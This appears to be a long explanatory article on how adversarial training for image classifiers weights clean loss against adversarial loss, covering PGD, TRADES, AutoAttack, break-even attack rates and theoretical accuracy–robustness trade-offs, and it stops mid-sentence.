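# How to weight clean-data loss against adversarial loss in robust training

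## The training objective and its three settings

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models reliable on inputs that an attacker has altered. Researchers developed it mainly on image classifiers, after finding that a change too small for a person to notice could make an accurate network mislabel a photograph. The method generates such altered images during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. It does not specify how to use the unaltered images. A developer can give them no separate loss, can add the usual loss on them, or can replace that usual loss with a loss on altered images. The choice affects how well the model handles unaltered inputs, the attacks used in training, and attacks not used in training. Developers who train language models to withstand harmful or injected prompts now face the same choice.

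### Clean loss and adversarial loss

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image, and returns a probability for each possible label. A neural network first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Training also needs a measure of how wrong an answer is. The usual measure is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label y:

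L(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The clean loss is the average of L over unmodified dataset examples. Many papers use "natural" to mean "clean".

An adversarial loss first needs a statement of what the attacker may do. This is the threat model, which assigns to each input x a set S(x) of permitted versions of it. In image research the most common threat model lets the attacker change every pixel by at most a small amount ε, often 8/255 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. This is an ℓ∞ bound. An ℓ2 bound instead limits the overall (Euclidean) size of the change. The adversarial loss is then the highest loss anywhere in the permitted set:

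L_adv(x, y) = maximum of L(x′, y) over all x′ in S(x)

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the average of this quantity the whole training objective. The inner problem is to find an altered input with a high loss, and the outer problem is to find model parameters that keep that loss low. This objective is appealing because, if the adversarial loss is close to zero, no permitted alteration fools the model, whatever algorithm the attacker uses to look for one.

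Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training usually approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from the clean image or a random point near it, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the permitted set, PGD moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. Training often repeats this process ten times for each image. To test the approximation, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based attacks will rarely do much better, though an isolated point with a far higher loss could still exist.

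### Why adversarial-only training still trains clean accuracy

The formal definition of a threat model in Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, requires the set S(x) to contain x itself. The attacker is always free to change nothing. Since the maximum over a set cannot be lower than the value at any one member, it follows that

L_adv(x, y) ≥ L(x, y)

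for every example and every model. The adversarial loss is a ceiling on the clean loss, and training that lowers the ceiling limits the clean loss too. Suppose the adversarial loss on some image is 0.2. The clean loss is then at most 0.2, and the model gives the correct label of the unaltered image a probability of at least 0.82.

Likewise, a model's robust error is never lower than its natural error. Robust error is the share of examples that some permitted change can make the model get wrong, and natural error is the share it gets wrong unaltered. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into natural error plus boundary error, the share of examples that the model gets right but that lie so close to its decision boundary that a permitted change can carry them across.

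A developer who drops the clean loss is still training for clean accuracy. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the adversarial-only model from Mądry's group correctly labelled 87.30% of test images when they were clean and 47.04% under a 20-step PGD attack. A network of the same design with ordinary training reached 95.29% on clean images.

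The eight-point gap shows the limits of the argument. The adversarial loss is an upper bound on the clean loss, so lowering it constrains the clean loss without minimising it, and the bound rises as the set of permitted perturbations grows. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports clean test accuracies of 95.25% for a network trained without attacks, 92.77% for one trained against ℓ2 attacks of size ε = 0.25, and 81.62% for one trained at ε = 1. The bound also assumes the exact maximum of the loss, but a short PGD run from a random starting point can end at an image with a lower loss than the clean one.

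### The natural-data term and the robustness term

Most variants of adversarial training fit one template, averaged over the training examples:

objective = natural-data term + β × robustness term

The weight β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The robustness term can be an adversarial loss or a penalty on how far an attack moves the model's outputs or internal features. The natural-data term has three settings: empty, the clean loss, or an adversarial loss.

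If the slot is empty and the robustness term is an adversarial loss, the template reduces to the objective of Mądry's group, and β only scales it. An empty slot does not work if the robustness term is only a penalty, because the penalty compares the model's output on the altered image with its output on the clean one and does not use the correct label. A classifier that gives the same output for every input therefore has a penalty of zero. Zhang and colleagues construct a small example in which a classifier that always answers "positive" has no boundary error but is wrong half the time.

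When the objective combines the clean loss with a robustness term, that term can be either an adversarial loss or a penalty on the difference between the model's outputs on clean and adversarial inputs. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) uses a weighted average, α times the clean loss plus 1 − α times the adversarial loss, and sets α to 0.5 in its baseline. TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, adds the penalty to the clean loss.

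Papers do not all use β in the same way, and this can mislead a reader who compares their settings. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, also write the objective as clean loss plus β times a robustness term, but their basic robustness term is the adversarial loss minus the clean loss. Multiplied out, this is

(1 − β) × clean loss + β × adversarial loss

In their notation, β = 1 trains on the adversarial loss alone, because the clean loss cancels, and β = 1/2 weights the two losses equally. In the template above, where the robustness term is the adversarial loss itself, β = 1 gives the equal weighting, up to a factor of two.

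An adversarial loss in the slot makes a real difference only in some cases. If the robustness term is the same adversarial loss, computed on the same altered images, the sum is

L_adv + β × L_adv = (1 + β) × L_adv

Multiplying an objective by a positive constant does not change where its minimum is, so training on the scaled objective is equivalent to adversarial-only training. Plain gradient descent takes steps that are 1 + β times as long, but dividing the learning rate by 1 + β cancels the difference.

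The setting becomes distinct when the robustness term is something else, such as a distance penalty or the loss under a second attack. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) uses a distance penalty. Its objective is an adversarial loss plus a weight times the distance between the logits on clean and altered images. Averaging the losses from an ℓ2 attack and an image-warping attack is an example with a second attack, where one loss goes in the slot and the other in the robustness term.

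### A worked example

In a simple example, a classifier has two labels and a single training image. The model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.4 on the altered one, so the attack succeeds. The clean loss is −log 0.9 = 0.105 and the adversarial loss is −log 0.4 = 0.916.

For the penalty, take the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, which is zero when the two are identical. From the clean output to the attacked one it is

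0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.4) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.6) ≈ 0.55

The direction matters, because KL divergence is not symmetric. Zhang and colleagues allow the two outputs in their penalty to change places, and Levi, Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, write the TRADES penalty with the attacked output first. That order gives 0.75 on the same image. With the first order, and the weight of 6 that Zhang's group used for its most robust models, the objective takes these values:

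| Natural-data term | Adversarial loss as robustness term, weight 1 | KL penalty as robustness term, weight 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.92 | 3.30 |
| Clean loss | 1.02 | 3.41 |
| Adversarial loss | 1.83 | 4.22 |

In the middle column, the last entry is twice the first. This is the rescaling described above, and it would hold for any image and any model. It would not hold if a second attack were added. If that attack lowered the correct label's probability to 0.6, its loss would be 0.511 and the two adversarial losses would sum to 1.43. The ratio between the two losses would be different on the next image, so no single constant could turn one objective into the other.

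In the right-hand column the three rows are different objectives. Any model whose output does not change under attack minimizes the top one, including a model that returns 0.5 for both labels on every image. With either loss in the slot, that model has a loss of 0.69. This is far below 3.41, so at a weight of 6 the objective on this one image favors it over the accurate but fragile model. A model that gave the correct label 0.9 on both versions would have a lower loss than either, at 0.105.

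The two lower rows differ in which image the correct label is applied to. The clean loss applies it to the unaltered image, which the model already classifies correctly, and the label contributes about 3% of the total. The adversarial loss applies it to the altered image, which the model misclassifies, and the label contributes about 22%.

### Two meanings of "training-time attack"

The phrase "training-time attack" is ambiguous. In adversarial training, the developer runs an attack such as PGD on the training images to produce altered examples for the model to learn from. The adversary that this training defends against alters inputs later, once the model is in use, and papers often call that threat a test-time attack. An attack that the developer used in training is a seen attack, and one of a kind or strength that the developer did not use is an unseen attack.

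The other meaning is data poisoning, in which an outsider tampers with the training data before or while the model learns. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) studies a form in which the attacker slightly changes correctly labelled training images so that the resulting model does badly on clean test images. The attacker doesn't need to alter any inputs after training. The two meanings are easy to confuse because adversarial training can defend against both. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026), it began as a defence against test-time attacks, and researchers later showed that it also works against poisoning.

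### Measuring accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack. A robust accuracy figure is incomplete without both the attack and the threat model, since 50% at ε = 4/255 and 50% at ε = 8/255 are different levels of robustness.

A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is, because it can miss altered images that would fool the model. Any robust accuracy measured by running attacks is therefore an upper limit on the true one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two weaknesses in PGD. The first is its fixed step size, which may suit one model and not another. The second is its use of cross-entropy loss. When the probability of the correct label is extremely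 close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant causes this without changing any of the network's decisions.

AutoAttack tests robustness with a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network labels it correctly under all four attacks. One CIFAR-10 network tested this way had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Its accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy version of PGD alone, but 40.22% under the full set. Across 49 published models without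 random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

AutoAttack is a minimum standard and remains a common benchmark. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) credits its continued use to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists each model's AutoAttack result beside the best known figure.

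The strength of the test attack can change which setting of the natural-data term appears best. Levi and colleagues compared adversarial-only training, TRADES, and MART on CIFAR-10, covering all three settings. MART combines a variant of the adversarial loss with a KL penalty. Under 20-step PGD, MART came first with 58.12%, followed by TRADES at 56.60% and adversarial-only training at 56.28%. Under AutoAttack, TRADES led with 53.08%, followed by adversarial-only training at 51.52%, and MART came last at 51.10%. Xie and Yuille raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 2,000 on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The accuracy of their adversarial-only model levelled off, but models trained on a standard mixture of clean and adversarial images kept losing accuracy, so a ten-step test would have overstated the robustness of the mixture-trained models.

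Union accuracy extends the worst-case count to several threat models by measuring the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every attack in a stated set. It can be lower than the accuracy under any single attack because different attacks cause errors on different images. Dai and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model adversarially on an ℓ2 attack alone. Its accuracy was 69.7% against that attack, 44.94% against one that shifts colours, 28.41% against an ℓ∞ attack and 2.08% against one that warps the image. The average over the four was 36.28%, and the union accuracy was 1.24%.

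## What the weight means and why the two losses conflict

The weight between the two losses can stand for how often attacks happen. Suppose that an attacker alters a share q of the inputs that a deployed model receives, always choosing the permitted version with the highest loss, and picks those inputs without regard to their content. The model's expected loss is then

(1 − q) × clean loss + q × adversarial loss

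This is Xie and Yuille's weighted average with q in place of 1 − α, so their baseline setting of 0.5 suits a model that is attacked on half of its inputs. If the objective is the clean loss plus β times the adversarial loss, dividing it by 1 + β gives q = β / (1 + β). For example, β = 3 corresponds to attacks on three quarters of inputs. The weight on a KL penalty like the one in TRADES can't be interpreted this way, because the penalty is not a loss on the correct label.

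Adversarial-only training corresponds to q = 1. *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models* (2020) makes this point by defining risk as the average loss over natural inputs and the disturbances that may affect them. The objective of Mądry's group is the special case in which an adversarial perturbation occurs with probability one. The paper also describes a more realistic environment, a city with regular fog and rain and a 0.1% chance of an adversarial perturbation on a street sign. At that rate, the adversarial loss would get a thousandth of the total weight.

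### The break-even share

Take two illustrative models. Model A labels 92% of clean inputs and 45% of attacked inputs correctly, and for Model B the figures are 85% and 55%. Their expected accuracies at an attack share of q are

A: 0.92 − 0.47q

B: 0.85 − 0.30q

The two are equal at q = 0.07 / 0.17, or about 0.41. Model A is better below that share and Model B above it. In general, the break-even share is the gap in clean accuracy divided by the sum of the clean and robust gaps. At an attack rate of 0.1%, Model A is right 91.95% of the time and Model B 84.97%, so robustness barely affects the comparison.

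Real models give similar figures. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks either on adversarial examples alone or on batches that were half clean and half adversarial. The last column is calculated from their results using the formula above.

| Largest change per pixel | Half-and-half: clean / robust accuracy | Adversarial-only: clean / robust accuracy | Break-even share |
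|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.13% / 69.10% | 89.64% / 69.92% | 0.37 |
| 4/255 | 88.27% / 55.60% | 86.54% / 57.79% | 0.44 |
| 8/255 | 84.72% / 37.56% | 79.57% / 41.93% | 0.54 |

A network with ordinary training had 92.20% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. At this attack strength, ordinary training gives the best expected accuracy if attackers alter fewer than 17% of inputs, half-and-half training if they alter between 17% and 54%, and adversarial-only training if they alter more than 54%.

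### Unequal costs of error

These calculations treat every error as equally bad. If an error on an attacked input costs K times as much as an error on a clean one, the break-even point satisfies

q / (1 − q) = clean gap / (K × robust gap)

For Models A and B, the right-hand side is 0.7 / K. With K = 10, the break-even share falls from 41% to 6.5%. K would have to be about 700 for Model B to be worthwhile at an attack rate of 0.1%.

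The rate and the cost both depend on the use. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) notes that a self-driving car will mostly meet regular street signs and rarely adversarial ones. In contrast, people who post prohibited material have a reason to alter it to get past an upload filter. The rate can also change with the model, since attackers have more reason to try when their attacks succeed.

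Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, define an operator's risk as the probability of damage multiplied by its cost. An attack does damage only if it changes the prediction and escapes detection. If a human reviewer catches half of the successful attacks on either model, and a caught attack costs nothing, K falls by half. With otherwise equal costs, the break-even share for Models A and B then rises from 0.41 to 0.58. But Klemenc and Trittenbach assume that larger changes are easier to notice, so a model that forces attackers to make larger changes gains more from a reviewer.

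In some applications, errors on clean data do the most harm. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Fine-tune with Dynamically Regulated Adversary*, give medical diagnosis and surgical robotics as examples. Instead of fixing the weight, they minimise the adversarial loss subject to the constraint that the clean loss is no higher than that of a model with ordinary training. The weight on the clean loss becomes a Lagrange multiplier, which penalises violations of the constraint. As written, the constraint is very strict, because the comparison model is defined as the one with the lowest clean loss, and another model can satisfy the constraint only by matching that loss.

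### Why a weight on losses is not a weight on accuracies

The break-even share compares accuracies, but the training weight multiplies losses. Accuracy counts each error once, while cross-entropy also depends on how wrong the model is. With two labels, a probability of 0.49 for the correct one gives a loss of 0.71 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, though each is a single error. Training needs a loss that changes gradually with the parameters, so it cannot use the error count directly. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), which also uses a tuning parameter to combine standard and adversarial risk, replaces the count with a convex surrogate loss.

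Expected loss and expected accuracy can favour different models. Suppose Model A has an average loss of 0.25 on clean inputs and 2.0 on attacked ones, and Model B has losses of 0.45 and 1.2. The models have equal expected loss at an attack share of 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80) = 0.20, about half the break-even share for accuracy. At an attack share of 0.3, Model B has the lower expected loss (0.675 against 0.775), but Model A has the higher expected accuracy (77.9% against 76.0%). A developer who set the weight to the true attack rate would therefore get Model B, the less accurate model.

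Experiments by Yang and colleagues show signs of this mismatch. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on the clean loss plus 0.5, 1 or 2 times the adversarial loss, which corresponds to attack shares of one third, one half and two thirds. If the weights acted on test accuracy, each network should have the highest expected accuracy at its own share. Instead, the network trained only on the adversarial loss, with 83.51% clean and 43.51% robust accuracy, had the highest at all three shares. At a share of one half it reached 63.5%, compared with 62.8% for the equally weighted network. The margins were about one point or less, so retraining could change the order. Even so, the attack rate is only a starting point for choosing the weight, and a developer still has to compare the trained models on validation data.

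### A case where the conflict is unavoidable

A weight matters only if the two goals compete. They compete partly because, during training, the two losses can have opposing gradients, and clean and altered images can disturb each other's statistics in batch normalisation layers. A more basic possibility is that no classifier could do well on both goals. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a simple data distribution they constructed.

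The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is strong. It equals y with probability p (say 0.95) and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak. Each is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all d has a standard deviation of only 1/√d. If η is at least 3/√d, the sign of the average is correct more than 99% of the time.

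An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η can subtract 2ηy from each weak feature. This moves the feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, giving it the distribution it would have under the opposite label. With η = 0.03, the change is 0.06 per feature, which is too small to reverse the strong feature's value of +1 or −1. But a classifier that relies on the average of 10,000 weak features falls from over 99% accuracy to under 1%.

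The bound applies to every classifier, and the proof needs only two error rates. Let u be the classifier's error rate when the strong and weak features both point to the correct label. Let v be its error rate when the weak features point to the correct label and the strong one to the wrong label. Averaged over the two labels, the clean error is

p × u + (1 − p) × v

Under the attack, the weak features always point to the wrong label. With probability p the strong feature is still right, and the classifier is correct only if it sides with the strong feature against the weak ones, which it does at rate v. With probability 1 − p every feature points to the wrong label, and the classifier is correct only at rate u. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore

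p × v + (1 − p) × u

Multiplying the clean error by p / (1 − p) gives p × v + (p² / (1 − p)) × u. This is at least as large as the accuracy under attack, because p² / (1 − p) is no smaller than 1 − p when p is 0.5 or more. Hence

robust accuracy ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × clean error

For p = 0.95, the multiplier on clean error is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. Tsipras and colleagues give the same figures. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

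The better classifier depends on q, the share of inputs that are attacked. Suppose the average of the weak features is always right on clean inputs and always wrong on attacked ones. Its expected accuracy is then 1 − q, while the strong feature is 95% accurate on both. The strong feature is therefore better once attackers alter more than 5% of inputs. More training data would not remove this tradeoff, because it comes from the data distribution itself.

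### Two points within reach of each other

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) gives an even smaller example, with only two possible inputs, 0 and ε. The input 0 occurs with probability p₀ and always has label 2, and the input ε always has label 1. A classifier can label both correctly, but adversarial-only training produces one whose clean error is the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₀. Training with equal weights on the clean and adversarial losses gives the same clean error.

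The result depends on the distance between the points. The attacker may move an input by up to ε, which is just enough to turn either point into the other, so the adversarial loss pushes the classifier towards both labels at both points. If p₀ = 0.3, the best compromise is to give label 1 a probability of 0.7 everywhere. The classifier then answers "1" for both inputs and is wrong 30% of the time.

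It also depends on the weights being equal. Suppose the adversarial share q is below one half. At the input 0, the clean loss puts a weight of (1 − q) × p₀ on label 2, which is correct, and attacks that start from the other point put a weight of q × (1 − p₀) on label 1. The classifier therefore picks the correct label at 0 if q is less than p₀, and by the same argument it does so at ε if q is less than 1 − p₀. With p₀ = 0.3, any adversarial share below 0.3 gives a classifier that labels both clean points correctly. From 0.3 upwards, the clean error stays at 30%.

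This error is "non-optimal" only on clean inputs. Suppose attackers alter half of all inputs. The constant answer "1" is right 70% of the time, while the classifier that is perfect on clean inputs fails on every attacked one and is right 50% of the time. The two are equally accurate when attackers alter 30% of inputs, which matches the adversarial weight of 0.3 at which the trained classifier changes. In this example, equal weighting is right for a developer who expects attacks on half of all inputs, but wrong for one who chose it only as a default.

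Stutz and colleagues avoid the contradiction by training the model to become less confident as an image moves away from the original, then rejecting low-confidence inputs at test time. With a suitable setting, this gives zero error on the two-point problem.

Real datasets differ from the example in some ways. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, clean error was 3.4% with half-and-half training and 5.9% with adversarial-only training. When low-confidence inputs were rejected, robust error was 56.0% with half-and-half training and 48.3% with adversarial-only training.

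### Well-separated classes

Both constructions assume that an attacker can make an input of one class look like an input of another. Researchers dispute whether this holds for real images, and they are still working on reconciling the two goals, as in *Robust Alignment* (2026).

Yang and colleagues reject the assumption for standard image benchmarks. They measured the distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label, defined as the largest difference in any pixel value. The smallest such distance in the CIFAR-10 training set is 0.212. The usual attack limit is 0.031, so attacked versions of two images can overlap only if the original images are within 0.062 of each other. Of their four datasets, SVHN comes closest to overlap, with a smallest distance of 0.094 and the same attack limit, after they removed three duplicate or noisy examples out of 73,257.

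They then proved that separation makes a perfect classifier possible. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of that class, and picks the class with the lowest score. A clean input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. A change smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label stays the same.

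The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues does not meet this condition, because its strong feature is sometimes wrong and its normal distributions overlap. The two-point problem does not meet it either, because its points are ε apart and the condition requires 2ε. The theorem shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists but gives no practical way to find one. The classifier's scores require the distance to every possible image of a class, and the measurements cover only the images in the datasets.

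The trained networks fell far short of this ideal. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the main comparison had 84.46% clean accuracy and 48.58% robust accuracy, while ordinary training gave 93.81% clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to poor generalisation. Their adversarial-only network had 99.84% clean accuracy on the training images but 83.51% on the test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the most robust network to 84.69% clean accuracy and 52.32% robust accuracy, but most of the gap remained.

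### Limited data

The difference between training and test results suggests another explanation. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, report an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 100% accuracy on both the clean and the altered training images. Its accuracy on clean test images was still eight points below that of an ordinarily trained network, the same gap that Zhang and colleagues found. The network was large enough to fit both sets of training images, so the loss of accuracy arose on new images.

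They reproduce the effect in a problem where the ideal predictor is both accurate and robust. The true function is a staircase, flat around each whole number, and nearly all inputs are whole numbers. A straight line fits those inputs well and takes few examples to learn. Robust training also requires the correct value just to either side of each training point, so the predictor must learn the steps. With 40 examples, the steps generalise badly to whole numbers missing from the training set. With 25,000 examples, the robust predictor is close to the true function and has the lower error of the two.

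Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show that correctly labelled extra data can do harm even in linear regression. A version of their example has three coefficients, with true values 1, 0 and some third number. A single training point reveals only the third. The method picks the solution with the smallest coefficients that fits the data, so it sets the first two to 0. If a second training point reveals that the first two sum to 1, the method sets both to 0.5, which moves the second coefficient away from its true value.

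The error in the first coefficient has fallen from 1 to 0.5, but the error in the second has risen from 0 to 0.5. The expected squared error weights each squared coefficient error by the variance of the inputs in that direction. If this variance is more than three times as large along the second direction as along the first, the extra point makes predictions worse. The harm disappears once the data determine all the coefficients.

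Raghunathan and colleagues therefore argue that a trade-off can arise even when the two goals are compatible. In their account, the permitted changes never alter the correct answer and an ideal predictor exists, but the conflict arises because there are too few examples to find it. More data should then help, and on subsets of CIFAR-10, the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew. They also found that robust self-training, which uses an ordinary model to label additional images, improved both clean and robust accuracy.

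The evidence on data size is mixed. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were few, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when they were plentiful. In the 2019 experiments, adversarial training gave a lower clean error than standard training on MNIST, and both converged to the same small error as data increased. Raghunathan and colleagues attributed the difference to a better starting point for optimisation. The claim that the gap would close completely on CIFAR-10 is an extrapolation, since it was still about eight points on the full training set.

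### The definition of robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, question a different premise, that a robust model should give the same probabilities for every permitted version of an input. The usual adversarial loss compares the model's output on an altered image with the label of the original, but the true probabilities may change between the two. If an image has a 90% chance of being a cat and a slightly blurrier version has a 60% chance, a model that reports 90% and 60% is right, yet the usual robust error penalises it for the difference. The true probabilities do not minimise that error, so training pushes the model towards outputs that are too smooth.

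Their alternative, SCORE, compares the output on each altered image with the true probabilities for that image. A model that matches the truth everywhere then has zero error, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict in the ideal case. Developers cannot compute SCORE directly because they do not know the true probabilities. Pang and colleagues show that, if a proper distance replaces the KL divergence, SCORE differs from the usual robust error by at most a constant, which measures how much the true probabilities vary within the permitted set. They therefore train with squared error instead of KL divergence.

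The change brought modest gains. In adversarial-only training on CIFAR-10, squared error with a cap on the loss raised clean accuracy from 82.46% to 82.80% and AutoAttack accuracy from 48.39% to 49.63%. With TRADES, it raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.75% and AutoAttack accuracy from 49.14% to 49.57%.

The argument concerns the training loss and leaves the usual accuracy test unchanged. Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely label stays the same throughout the permitted set, even if its probability varies. Under that assumption, SCORE and the usual definition count the same errors. Tsipras and colleagues' distribution violates the assumption, so a better loss would not remove the conflict there. Pang and colleagues also accept that a trade-off can persist when training data are limited.

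The weight still mattered under the new loss in their larger experiments, which added a million generated images. Lowering β in TRADES from 4 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 87.89% to 89.28% and reduced AutoAttack accuracy from 61.11% to 60.13%, which gives a break-even share of 0.59. Raising β from 4 to 6 lowered clean accuracy to 86.64% and AutoAttack accuracy to 60.78%, so no attack rate would justify the higher weight.

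## No natural-data term: resisting the attacks used in training

Adversarial-only training omits the clean-data loss, which suits a developer who expects attacks on every input. A large comparison on ImageNet also supports this approach, since removing clean images from training nearly doubled accuracy under a strong attack. How well that result generalizes depends on its cause.

### The min-max problem and its algorithm

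Mądry and colleagues train on the average adversarial loss alone. This makes training a min-max problem, in which the developer chooses parameters to minimise a loss that the attacker then maximises. Because the attacker moves second, each candidate network's loss comes from the inputs that are worst for that network. The statistician Abraham Wald was studying problems of this form by the 1940s.

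On CIFAR-10, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and run PGD on each one from a random starting point, with seven steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255 per pixel.
2. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels, and update the parameters to lower it.
3. Discard the altered images and start again with the next batch.

Each update needs eight gradient computations, seven for the attack and one for the parameters, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. Adding a clean loss would increase that by only an eighth, so leaving it out saves little.

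The clean image only sets the centre of the permitted set, and the loss on it plays no part unless it happens to be the worst input. Step 2 treats the altered image as fixed, although changing the parameters would also change which input is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this. At a maximum, a small permitted shift in the input leaves the loss almost unchanged, so the gradient calculation can ignore the shift. The gradient of the worst-case loss is therefore the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst input.

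The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. These networks do not meet those conditions exactly, because common network units have sharp corners and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The support for step 2 is therefore partly experimental. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 50.0% accuracy under the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% under a 20-step version.

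The method also needs a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some learned to give the same answer for every image, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate. On ImageNet, Xie and Yuille found that going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 percentage points in adversarial-only training, but raised clean accuracy by 0.5 points in ordinary training.

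*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) derives the same objective as a limiting case of a model in which the attack is random. Training in this model averages the probability of the correct label over the altered inputs that an attacker might produce. It reduces to adversarial-only training when the attacker always chooses the single worst input and training returns a single set of parameters. If the attacker sometimes left the input unchanged, the average would also include the clean input.

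### Removing clean images on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille trained a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet and let the attack change each pixel by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit on CIFAR-10. They trained against a 30-step targeted PGD attack, designed to make the network output a particular wrong label drawn at random from the 1,000 classes. They tested with the same kind of attack, run for 2,000 steps.

The baseline weighted the clean and adversarial losses equally and reached 20.9% accuracy under the test attack. Xie and Yuille kept the adversarial images in each batch and removed 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of their clean counterparts. Removing some of the clean images improved robustness significantly, and removing all of them gave the best accuracy, 39.2%. Keeping the clean images and adding a penalty on the difference between clean and adversarial logits gave only 23.0%.

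These figures are high partly because the attacker had to make the model output a particular label. Accuracy would be lower against an attacker who accepts any wrong label, since that attacker has more ways to succeed.

As attacks ran longer, accuracy levelled off only for the network trained on adversarial images alone. Xie and Yuille attribute the other networks' continued decline to batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance across a batch. After training, the network uses fixed averages of these statistics. Adversarial images produced larger means and variances than clean ones, so statistics from a mixed batch did not describe either kind well.

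To test this explanation, they replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which calculates statistics separately for each image. A network trained on the full mixture of clean and adversarial images then had 39.5% accuracy against a 500-step attack and 39.0% against a 2,000-step attack. Giving each kind of image its own batch normalisation had a similar effect.

The clean loss itself therefore explains little of the 18.3-point gap, most of which came from processing both kinds of image with shared statistics. The group-normalised network also had 67.5% clean accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the adversarial-only network. On these figures, adversarial-only training gives better expected accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 96% of inputs. However, the two networks differ in normalisation as well as training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the clean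 loss.

The strength of the training attack mattered much more when training included clean images. When a five-step training attack replaced the 30-step one, the adversarial-only network still had 35.9% accuracy against a 2,000-step attack, but the batch-normalised mixture network fell from 20.9% to almost zero. The mixture network had apparently learned to resist short attacks without becoming robust across the full set of permitted perturbations.

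Xie and Yuille also report exceptions. When they lowered the pixel limit to 8/255, networks with ordinary batch normalisation withstood strong attacks even when the training mixture included clean images. They cite similar findings on smaller datasets, including CIFAR-10, and suggest that clean and adversarial images differ less in these cases. This fits the CIFAR-10 results of Tsipras and colleagues, in which adversarial-only training gained only 4.4 points of robust accuracy over half-and-half training at 8/255. Removing clean images may therefore help less on easier problems than it did on ImageNet.

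### Batch composition under one-step attacks

An older ImageNet experiment seems to point the other way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, varied the number of adversarial images, k, in batches of m = 32. Each adversarial image replaced its clean original, so the batch size stayed the same. Their loss was

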